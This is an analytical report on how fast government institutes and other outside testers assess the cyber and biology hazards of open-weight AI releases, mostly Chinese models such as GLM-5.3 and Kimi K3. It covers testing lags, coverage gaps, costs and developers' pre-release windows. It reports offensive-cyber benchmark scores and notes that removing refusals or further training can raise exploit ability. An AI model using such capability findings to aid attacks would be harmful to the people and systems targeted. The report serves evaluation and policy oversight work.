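The assumption behind this is almost certainly too pessimistic, because testers have run many models without naming them. If Concordia AI had assessed most of the 15 at its usual delay of 8 to 21 weeks, the median delay for the whole list would be roughly two to three months. None of these estimates is firm, but a figure of five or six weeks holds only for the models that outsiders tested.

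At least 11 of the 27 releases old enough to count (41%) had a serious assessment within eight weeks, or 12 (44%) if Dual Use assessed GLM-5.1 in that time. The 27 exclude Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is too new.

### Changing the list

| List or rule | Releases | With a serious assessment, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Main list | 28 | 13 |
| Chinese developers only | 23 | 12 |
| Main list plus four dated revisions | 32 | 16 |
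| Main list, government assessments only | 28 | 7 |
| Models that led the open-weight or Chinese field since November 2025 | 6 | 5 |

Of the four revisions, R1-0528, the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, and Qwen 3 Thinking have hazard-task assessments. Concordia AI published an assessment of the fourth, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, on November 26, 2026, 15 weeks after the date in the model's name, but it is unclear whether it included hazard tasks. Adding these four raises the share from 46% to 50%, and revisions were left out to avoid that inflation.

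Coverage looks best on the list of leaders: Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro. The first five each had a government assessment within 36 days. K3.1 Pro has no established assessment, but its weights had been public for less than four weeks by the end of November. On this evidence, the institutes have done well at testing the models that matter most for cyber.

But the argument is partly circular. Most of those five models are called leaders because CAISI or UK AISI tested them and found that they led, so a strong model that neither institute tested would not get the label. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, both from early 2026, may well have led for a time. Adding them would lower the figure to five out of eight.

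An independent index avoids the circularity, but general and cyber rankings differ. In August, Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's top model the same score, 53, with Kimi K3 ahead of both, according to Bloomberg's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. In June it had placed GLM-5.2 seven points above V4 Pro. For cyber, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the research group Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. This supports CAISI's choice of GLM-5.3, but it can't show which models led in early 2026.

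### Changing the clock

Measuring from the release of the weights changes only two of the government lags on the main list by more than a few days. Kimi K3's lag falls from seven days to minus four, and GLM-5.3's falls from 34 days to about 20. Ding and Anderson confirm that GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, as Z.ai had promised. The median of the seven government lags falls from 34 days to 31.

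The choice of tester matters more. Counting the first serious assessment by anyone cuts the median delay for the same seven releases from 34 days to between 13 and 30, depending on exactly when DeepSeek released V4 Pro. R1's delay falls by 209 days.

For some developers, the measured delay could depend heavily on which release date is used as the start. xAI offered Grok-2 as a service in August 2024 and published the weights a year later. An assessment published in September 2025 would have been a year late for people worried about misuse of the service, but only weeks late for people worried about modified copies. A single median delay that includes such a release would be hard to interpret.

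Sources also differ on the end date. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* places CAISI's GLM-5.3 report in late September, but Fasano and colleagues give the exact day, September 17, which makes their date more reliable. A late-September date would add up to 13 days to the measured delay.

### Releases without an established assessment

The 15 releases in this group come from eight developers:

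| Developer | Country | On the list | Without an established serious assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | China | 7 | GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6, GLM-5 |
| Moonshot | China | 6 | Kimi K2.5, K2.6, K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | China | 5 | V3.2 |
| MiniMax | China | 3 | M2, M3 |
| Alibaba | China | 2 | Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B |
| Meta | United States | 2 | Llama 4 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | Mistral Large 2, Mistral Large 3 |
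| xAI | United States | 1 | Grok-2 |

Of the 15 releases without an established assessment, eleven are Chinese, two American and two French. Only one of the five Western releases has an established assessment, compared with 12 of the 23 Chinese ones. Five releases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the table relies mostly on assessments of Chinese models. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat missing outside tests as a problem only with Chinese releases.

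DeepSeek has the best record, with four of its five releases assessed. Moonshot and Z.ai have each had about half of theirs assessed. Alibaba has the weakest record relative to how widely people use its models. Ding and Anderson note that Alibaba's Qwen has ranked among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. CAISI included a Qwen model in its Kimi K2 Thinking assessment but reported only a censorship score for it. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 comparison included smaller Qwen 3 models but not Qwen3-235B.

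Low ability explains some of the missing assessments, but not all. In June 2026, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had almost the same score on Artificial Analysis' general index. CAISI and UK AISI published cyber results for V4 Pro. CAISI published safeguards results for K2.6 as a comparison in its GLM-5.2 report. M3 has no confirmed serious assessment. The three models could differ much more in cyber ability than in general ability, but outsiders cannot know without tests of all three.

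Downloads don't explain the pattern either. K2 Thinking received two assessments within 36 days despite relatively few downloads. Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Calculating coverage weighted by downloads would require comparable monthly figures for all 28 releases, and the result would depend heavily on how one treats the many smaller Qwen models.

Weighting by criminal use might give a more favourable figure, because DeepSeek is the developer with the best testing coverage, and Ding and Anderson report that its models are particularly popular with hackers. They also cite the security firm CrowdStrike, which said attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But known attacks are a poor sample of all attacks, and an attacker who runs a private copy of a Qwen or MiniMax model may leave no sign of which model it was.

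Moonshot and Tencent say they reduced offensive cyber ability in their latest models, K3.1 Pro and Hy4, before releasing them. If that worked, the models may be safer than their general ability suggests. Further training might restore that ability, so an outside test would be especially useful. Moonshot has published some figures, but no outside assessment of either company's claim has been confirmed. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship private, so outsiders can test that model only through a service.

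### Whether reports are getting faster

In order of release, the government lags are 253, 125, 40, 36, 30 or less, 31, 7 and 34 days. Most of the fall comes from the first three, which are for R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI published the results for all three in one report, so the older models necessarily had longer lags. The fall from 253 to 40 days therefore doesn't show that CAISI's testing got faster.

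The start of the series also reflects when CAISI was told to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI said its DeepSeek evaluation responded to the president's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The plan came out in July 2025, six months into R1's 253-day delay.

Without the DeepSeek report, the five remaining lags are 36, 30 or less, 31, 7 and 34 days. Only the 7-day lag, for Kimi K3, stands out, and that assessment was preliminary. The next government report, on GLM-5.3, took 34 days. Without K3, there is no clear trend from November 2025 to September 2026.

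Testing itself may not have become much faster either. CAISI says it evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025, so it finished within 24 days of the release and then took at least 12 more to publish. It finished testing GLM-5.2 after 22 days and published nine days later. But the GLM-5.2 assessment was much broader, with nearly twice as many benchmarks as well as tests of refusals and hijacking. This is the best evidence of improvement, because it suggests that by mid-2026 CAISI could do considerably more work in about the same time.

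The picture is slightly better when all testers are counted. Of the 18 releases up to December 2025, seven had an established assessment within eight weeks. Of the nine 2026 releases that have been out long enough, four or five did, compared with the three or four expected at the earlier rate. Chance could easily explain a difference of one or two releases, especially since missing assessments could change either count.

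A simple comparison of average lags would exaggerate the improvement. An assessment that takes a year can already appear in the record for a 2024 release, as with Llama 3.1 405B, but not yet for a 2026 release. The recent average therefore includes only the quick tests until the slower ones arrive. Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813, at 15 weeks, is an early sign that slower ones are arriving.

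Testers also move fastest on models that attract attention. Kimi K3's ability made headlines when it was released, and Z.ai itself warned that GLM-5.3 was good at exploiting software flaws. It is sensible to test such models first, but short lags for them don't show that testers would notice a little-publicized release with an unexpected ability in biology. The 2026 lags in the table are all for cyber tests.

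Faster testing can also be less accurate. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below the 2.80 for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute checked the logs and found that the model had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it may have built attacks that it never submitted.

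The institute then changed three settings that control how the test program handles the model's earlier reasoning, and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, reversing their order. A tester that published the first result would have reported sooner, but would have told defenders that the more dangerous model was nearly harmless. The recorded running time for GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks was only about 74 hours, so a careful check need not add months.

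The corrected test also helps clarify whether GLM-5.3's 50 full exploits came from repeated success against only a few flaws, which Anthropic's result left open. In the Japanese test, with one attempt per task, the model achieved full code execution on seven different flaws. Defenders learned this 11 weeks after the model's launch, though CAISI's report had given them reason to worry six weeks earlier.

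## Why some releases were tested late or not at all

Three things could explain the late and missing assessments. Testers may lack the staff, computers or ready-made tests to do more. They may have the means but prioritize other models or hazards. Or they may have to wait until they can download the weights, or struggle to run a very large model once they have it.

| If the limit is | Delays should | Releases without a test should be |
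|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Shrink as staff, computing power and reusable tests grow | The less capable ones |
| Priorities | Be shortest for the models and hazards the tester's government or funders care about | Outside the tester's preferred hazard or country, or little publicised, even when the tester has time |
| Access | Run from the day the weights appear | Late to become downloadable, or hard to host |

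The explanations overlap, since a tester with unlimited staff would not have to choose which releases to test. But each fits some parts of the record much better than others.

### What one more test costs

Running an existing cyber test on another model is cheap. UK AISI estimates that a long run of 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2 costs $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, so ten would cost about $460. Five attempts at each of the 70 short tasks would add about $400 at the same rate, even if every attempt used its full 2.5 million tokens. At advertised prices, the total would be less than $1,000 for GLM-5.2 and less than $50 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though UK AISI used other providers and may have paid more or less. General benchmarks cost about as much. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists a cost of $1,238.50 for running that model through nine evaluations.

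These bills don't include staff time, which is harder to measure. An institute's total headcount or budget is a poor guide, because the same staff also test closed models, write new tasks and brief officials. CAISI lists the chips and settings it used for GLM-5.2 but not the hours its staff worked. It completed the assessment 22 days after the model's release, and staff must have spent some of that time setting up the model and checking results.

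Reusable tests save time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, and CAISI adapted it to run in Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. CAISI also used a version of FrontierScience that UK AISI had already prepared. The fastest government assessment on record, the joint test of Kimi K3, combined ExploitBench with The Last Ones, so CAISI and UK AISI didn't have to write any new tests. We would expect reuse to speed up testing in this way if capacity were the main limit.

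But when tests can be reused, cost is a less likely explanation for some omissions. By the time CAISI published the GLM-5.2 report, it had run DeepSeek V4 Pro on several other benchmarks and Kimi K2.6 on its refusal tests. It had ExploitBench working in the same period but reported no ExploitBench score for either model, though one would have greatly strengthened its claim that GLM-5.2 led open-weight models in cyber. Computing costs can hardly have been the obstacle. CAISI may have been short of staff or thought the scores weren't worth the trouble.

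A cheap run can also be wrong, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found when its first test of GLM-5.3 made the model look nearly harmless. Staff have to read the logs and adjust the set-up, and their work doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through the public service, without needing the weights or its own chips, but still published later than CAISI. Staff time is a likelier cause of that delay than hardware.

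### Biology needs experts before the first model

Software can score most cyber tasks, but biology questions need one specialist to write them, another to check them, and several more to take the test so that a model's score can be compared with theirs.

OpenAI's test of faulty laboratory procedures, with 156 questions about 52 procedures and 12 experts for comparison, gives an idea of the work involved in such testing. If each procedure took a scientist two days to write up, add errors to and check, and each expert spent one day on the test, the total would be 116 working days before any model answered a question. These times are invented, but the order of magnitude seems reasonable. An experiment in which novices try to follow a model's advice in a real laboratory would take far more work.

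That difference in cost helps explain why at least 11 releases have had an outside cyber test on hazard tasks and only two or three have had one in biology. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because nearly all the expense comes before the first model is tested. Once the questions exist, another model can answer all 156 in a few hours. The organisations that own good biology tests could have run them on GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 for little more than the price of the tokens.

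When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it had already done some of the work needed to measure accuracy as well as relevance. Each question in its private biology set has a scoring guide that lists the details a relevant answer would contain. Someone with expertise must have written those guides. CAISI would still need to determine whether a model had combined the right details correctly, which takes more expert work but much less than starting from nothing.

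Secrecy may better explain this case. A list of the dangerous questions that an open-weight model answers correctly would be useful to an attacker, but a single overall score, shown alongside the scores of a few closed models and some human experts, would reveal much less.

### Hosting very large models

A model's parameters must fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's H200, one of the three chip types that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. The next table shows the smallest number of H200 chips that could hold each model.

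| Model | Memory for parameters (GB) | H200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, one byte per parameter | 72 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B, one byte per parameter | 235 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3, one byte per parameter | 753 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3, two bytes per parameter | 1,506 | 11 |
| Kimi K3, as released | 1,560 | 12 |
| A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, one byte each | 2,800 | 20 |

A real set-up needs more memory than this, because it also has to hold the text the model is working on. Servers commonly hold eight such chips, so GLM-5.3 fits on one server at one byte per parameter and Kimi K3 needs two servers. A tester could compress GLM-5.3 further. In *GLM-5.3*, the German site KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. Compression that severe can make a model noticeably worse, so a low score would be hard to interpret.

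If an H200 rented for $5 an hour, eight of them would cost about $21,000 for the 22 days that CAISI took to evaluate GLM-5.2. That is a lot for a small non-profit but very little for a government institute. Testers can also pay a hosting company by the token instead of renting chips, as METR did with DeepSeek R1. The harder problem for METR was finding a host that kept no copy of its private tasks.

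Hosting does not appear to have been the main obstacle, since outsiders seem to have tested large models more than small ones. Neither Qwen2.5-72B nor Qwen3-235B has an established serious assessment, although either would fit on one or two chips. GLM-5.2, which is about as large as GLM-5.3, has several, and so does Kimi K3 if one counts Z.ai's comparison.

Delays in releasing weights explain little either. Of the 15 releases without an established assessment, 11 had downloadable weights on launch day. Outsiders clearly had to wait for weights only with Grok-2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

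Access matters more for the timing of tests that did happen. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did not use Z.ai's service. If it did the same with GLM-5.3, it couldn't have started until the weights came out in late August. It published about three weeks after that, compared with 31 days for GLM-5.2. Waiting for the weights would then account for up to two of the nearly five weeks between GLM-5.3's launch and CAISI's report. The institutes did not wait for Kimi K3's weights, and the limits of Moonshot's hosting narrowed the test instead of delaying it.

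### Mandates, selection rules and prior commitments

The instructions CAISI has received explain the nationality of the models it tests. Under the AI Action Plan, it must evaluate Chinese models. It also has instructions to assess the abilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and security flaws or foreign influence that might come with adversaries' models. All its published assessments of open-weight releases on the main list are of Chinese models. It has published no assessment of Llama 4 or Mistral Large 3, which are also open-weight.

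The mandate also helps explain how CAISI uses its time. A government that wants to know who is ahead needs scores in mathematics and software as well as hacking. In the GLM-5.2 report, seven of the nine capability benchmarks measured something other than cyber ability. Three of these were mathematics contests for school students, and all five models in the table scored 95% or more on them, so the results were almost no help in telling which model was better. Dropping the contests would have saved little money, but their inclusion shows that the report had purposes besides finding dangerous abilities.

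CAISI seems to have chosen among Chinese models more by expected ability than by how widely they were used. An agency told to study adoption might have started with Alibaba's widely downloaded Qwen models, but CAISI concentrated on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

UK AISI says it chooses models that could be the best open-weight models at cyber tasks. This rule is sensible for a team with limited time, but it would miss a model that was unusually good at biology and only average at hacking. It also requires UK AISI to guess how capable a model is before testing it, and the developer's own figures may not help. Z.ai had published no cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2, so UK AISI presumably had to rely on coding results, general scores or early trials.

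UK AISI's tests from 2025 are the clearest case where a shortage of staff or chips cannot explain the missing evidence, because it ran the tests but did not publish the scores.

Commitments to other developers probably take up testers' time as well. CAISI is also the American industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. When a company offers a closed model for testing before launch, testers must finish by the launch date for their work to be useful. They have no such deadline for an open-weight model that is already out. METR's record fits this pattern. On the same day, it published a full report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a single figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, and it has published no report on a Chinese model since. Each evaluation may also have required more resources after METR enlarged its set of tasks. If so, METR had capacity for fewer evaluations and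 chose which models to drop according to its priorities.

The effect of publicity on which models get tested is harder to separate from the effect of ability. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as "capturing Silicon Valley's attention", which may be why Graphistry and Semgrep tested it so quickly. Security companies gain more from testing a famous model. But GLM-5.2 was famous because it was good, so a tester choosing by ability alone would have picked it too. MiniMax-M3 is a better test of the two explanations, because it matched V4 Pro's general score but got much less attention, and no serious assessment of it has been established.

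### The case for triage

Many of these gaps could be sensible. Testing a model is worthwhile if

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the result changes what somebody does, B is the benefit of the better decision, and C is the cost, including the other tests that the staff could have done. For an open-weight model well behind closed models that testers have already examined, p may be very small. Defenders know that the ability exists, and they know roughly when a free version will arrive.

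The gap in ability supports this. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times. The two sets of scenarios were not identical. Barry finds that GLM-5.3 matches the cyber ability of closed models from six to seven months earlier. A bank that has prepared for attackers with Astra's skills would learn little from testing GLM-5.3, and even less from testing a weaker model. New abilities nearly always appear in closed models first, and a week spent testing MiniMax-M3 leaves less time to test the next closed model.

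*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that early tests of open-weight models suggest the alarm may be greater than the threat. It cites Kimi K3, which failed to build a single full exploit in the joint test. If the best open-weight models can't do this, testers have good reason to skip weaker ones.

### Where triage goes wrong

A closed model at the same level is often less dangerous to the public than its score suggests, because ordinary customers can use it only through the developer's filters and monitoring. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. The release of an equally capable open-weight model is therefore new information even if closed models already had the ability, because attackers can use it without monitoring for the first time.

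A test isn't needed to show that open-weight models lack these safeguards, as a defender of triage could point out, but it is needed to show how capable a model is, because forecasts based on the usual gap between open-weight and closed models can be wrong. In 2025, UK AISI found that this gap was six to ten months. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so on that basis an open-weight equivalent was due between August and December. GLM-5.2 matched it on short hacking tasks in June, so cyber defenders who trusted the forecast would have had at least two months less to prepare than they expected. The forecast held up on long attacks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from November 2025.

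General scores are a poor substitute for a hazard test, because models that look equal to a tester choosing by general ability can differ widely in dangerous skills. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' index in August 2026, but Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 32.2% for K3. Z.ai had an interest in that comparison, but outside testers later confirmed that GLM-5.3 can build full exploits. The reassurance that DeepLearning.AI drew from the July test of K3 therefore does not extend to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched 22 days after the institutes published their K3 results.

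The rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is the most striking example. Z.ai says that both use the same base model and that every improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. These are its own figures:

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
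| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Attack-building tasks completed, of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | General work at a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |

GLM-5.3, launched 59 days after GLM-5.2, was only modestly better at finding flaws, but its score for exploiting them more than doubled. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of science knowledge, hardly changed. CAISI had measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, and DeepLearning.AI reports 91.7% for GLM-5.3. A tester who used science questions to decide whether a minor new version needed testing would have skipped GLM-5.3.

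According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai trained the model in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, some of them built by AI agents. A separate grading agent first checked that each task was solvable, and its verdict counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Some tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Z.ai says the model's cyber ability then grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up this training.

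GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone with enough computing power and skill could have started training similar to Z.ai's. The 21% to 24% that testers measured on ExploitBench fairly described the model as released, but Z.ai's result suggests that the same model could score at least twice as high with further training. A state could probably reproduce that training, but few criminals could.

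Triage still works when a developer reports its own exploit scores. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on launch day, so testers didn't need to discover the jump themselves, and CAISI later tested the model. Triage works badly when a developer reports no such results, and Z.ai had reported none two months earlier.

The cost of testing also differs greatly between hazards. A standard set of automated cyber tasks takes around $1,000 in tokens and a few days of a specialist's time, so even a small chance of a surprising result justifies running it on every leading developer's main release. Long assessments, with a set-up tuned to the model and its refusals removed, are expensive enough that testers have to choose which models to assess. Triage is hardest in biology, because testers need to know how far an open-weight model trails the leading models, and for most Chinese models nobody has published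 a biology test good enough to show that.

### The two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights

Developers can reduce the problem by letting outsiders test a model before they publish its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. His claim seems to be right, though he was not fully independent, because Concordia AI was soon to publish a safety framework written jointly with Z.ai.

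Sources disagree about when Z.ai released the weights. KIberblick gives August 28, while the Italian site noze, in *GLM-5.3*, gives August 25, three days before Z.ai's deadline. Outsiders therefore had between 11 and 14 days before the release.

Axios reported that Z.ai gave a group of security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai did not clearly identify them. Qubrid AI, which hosts models for customers, described itself as a launch partner but was still waiting for access during the safety window. A copy of the application form on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, is addressed to organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology, a range that excludes very few applicants.

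ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names organisations that had worked with Z.ai on earlier trials, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Z.ai reported the results on launch day, so the trials took place before the two-week window, in which the same organisations may or may not have taken part. The trials looked for flaws in other people's software. The results are useful evidence of ability, but they don't count as an outside assessment because Z.ai helped run the trials and published the results itself.

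Ordinary customers could apparently use GLM-5.3 during the window too. DeepLearning.AI lists it as available through Z.ai's paid API and its subscriptions, which started at $18 a month. Artificial Analysis ran its nine general evaluations while it still listed the model as proprietary, so at least one independent tester evaluated the model without having the weights. The restrictions on partners probably applied to the most sensitive cyber functions, which Z.ai said it would offer only to verified users.

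No outside test of GLM-5.3's hazardous capabilities appears to have come out before the weights. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), written just after the release, warned readers that the security results came from Z.ai and that nobody had independently certified them. CAISI published its results about three weeks later. Until then, the public debate relied on Z.ai's own numbers. On August 17, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's launch page when he warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

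The window was too short for a full assessment at the usual pace. If Z.ai had given CAISI the weights on launch day and CAISI had worked as fast as it did on GLM-5.2, it would have finished on September 5. A preliminary test was possible, since the two institutes had published one of Kimi K3 seven days after that model launched. But they would have had to run the test through Z.ai's service, where the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A low score might have reflected those systems more than the model's ability.

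Most of the protection Z.ai described would not remain in place after release in any case, and Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people would modify the model. As one check, the licence requires some large companies that sell access to the model to pass a Z.ai security review, but this doesn't affect a criminal with a private copy. The revenue threshold for the review is $10 billion, according to noze.

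The delay also applied only to the larger model. While that model's weights were still pending, DeepLearning.AI reported that Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a 320-billion-parameter version, under a permissive licence. The report gave no cyber scores for Flash, so it is unclear whether the smaller model needed the same precaution.

Z.ai had also announced the approximate release date before the assessments were finished. Testers working to such a date can help a developer fix weak refusals, but they are unlikely to persuade it not to publish. Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3 and released the weights on the promised day, after the institutes had published their results. Those results were fairly reassuring, so neither case shows what a Chinese developer would do if an outside test found something much worse.
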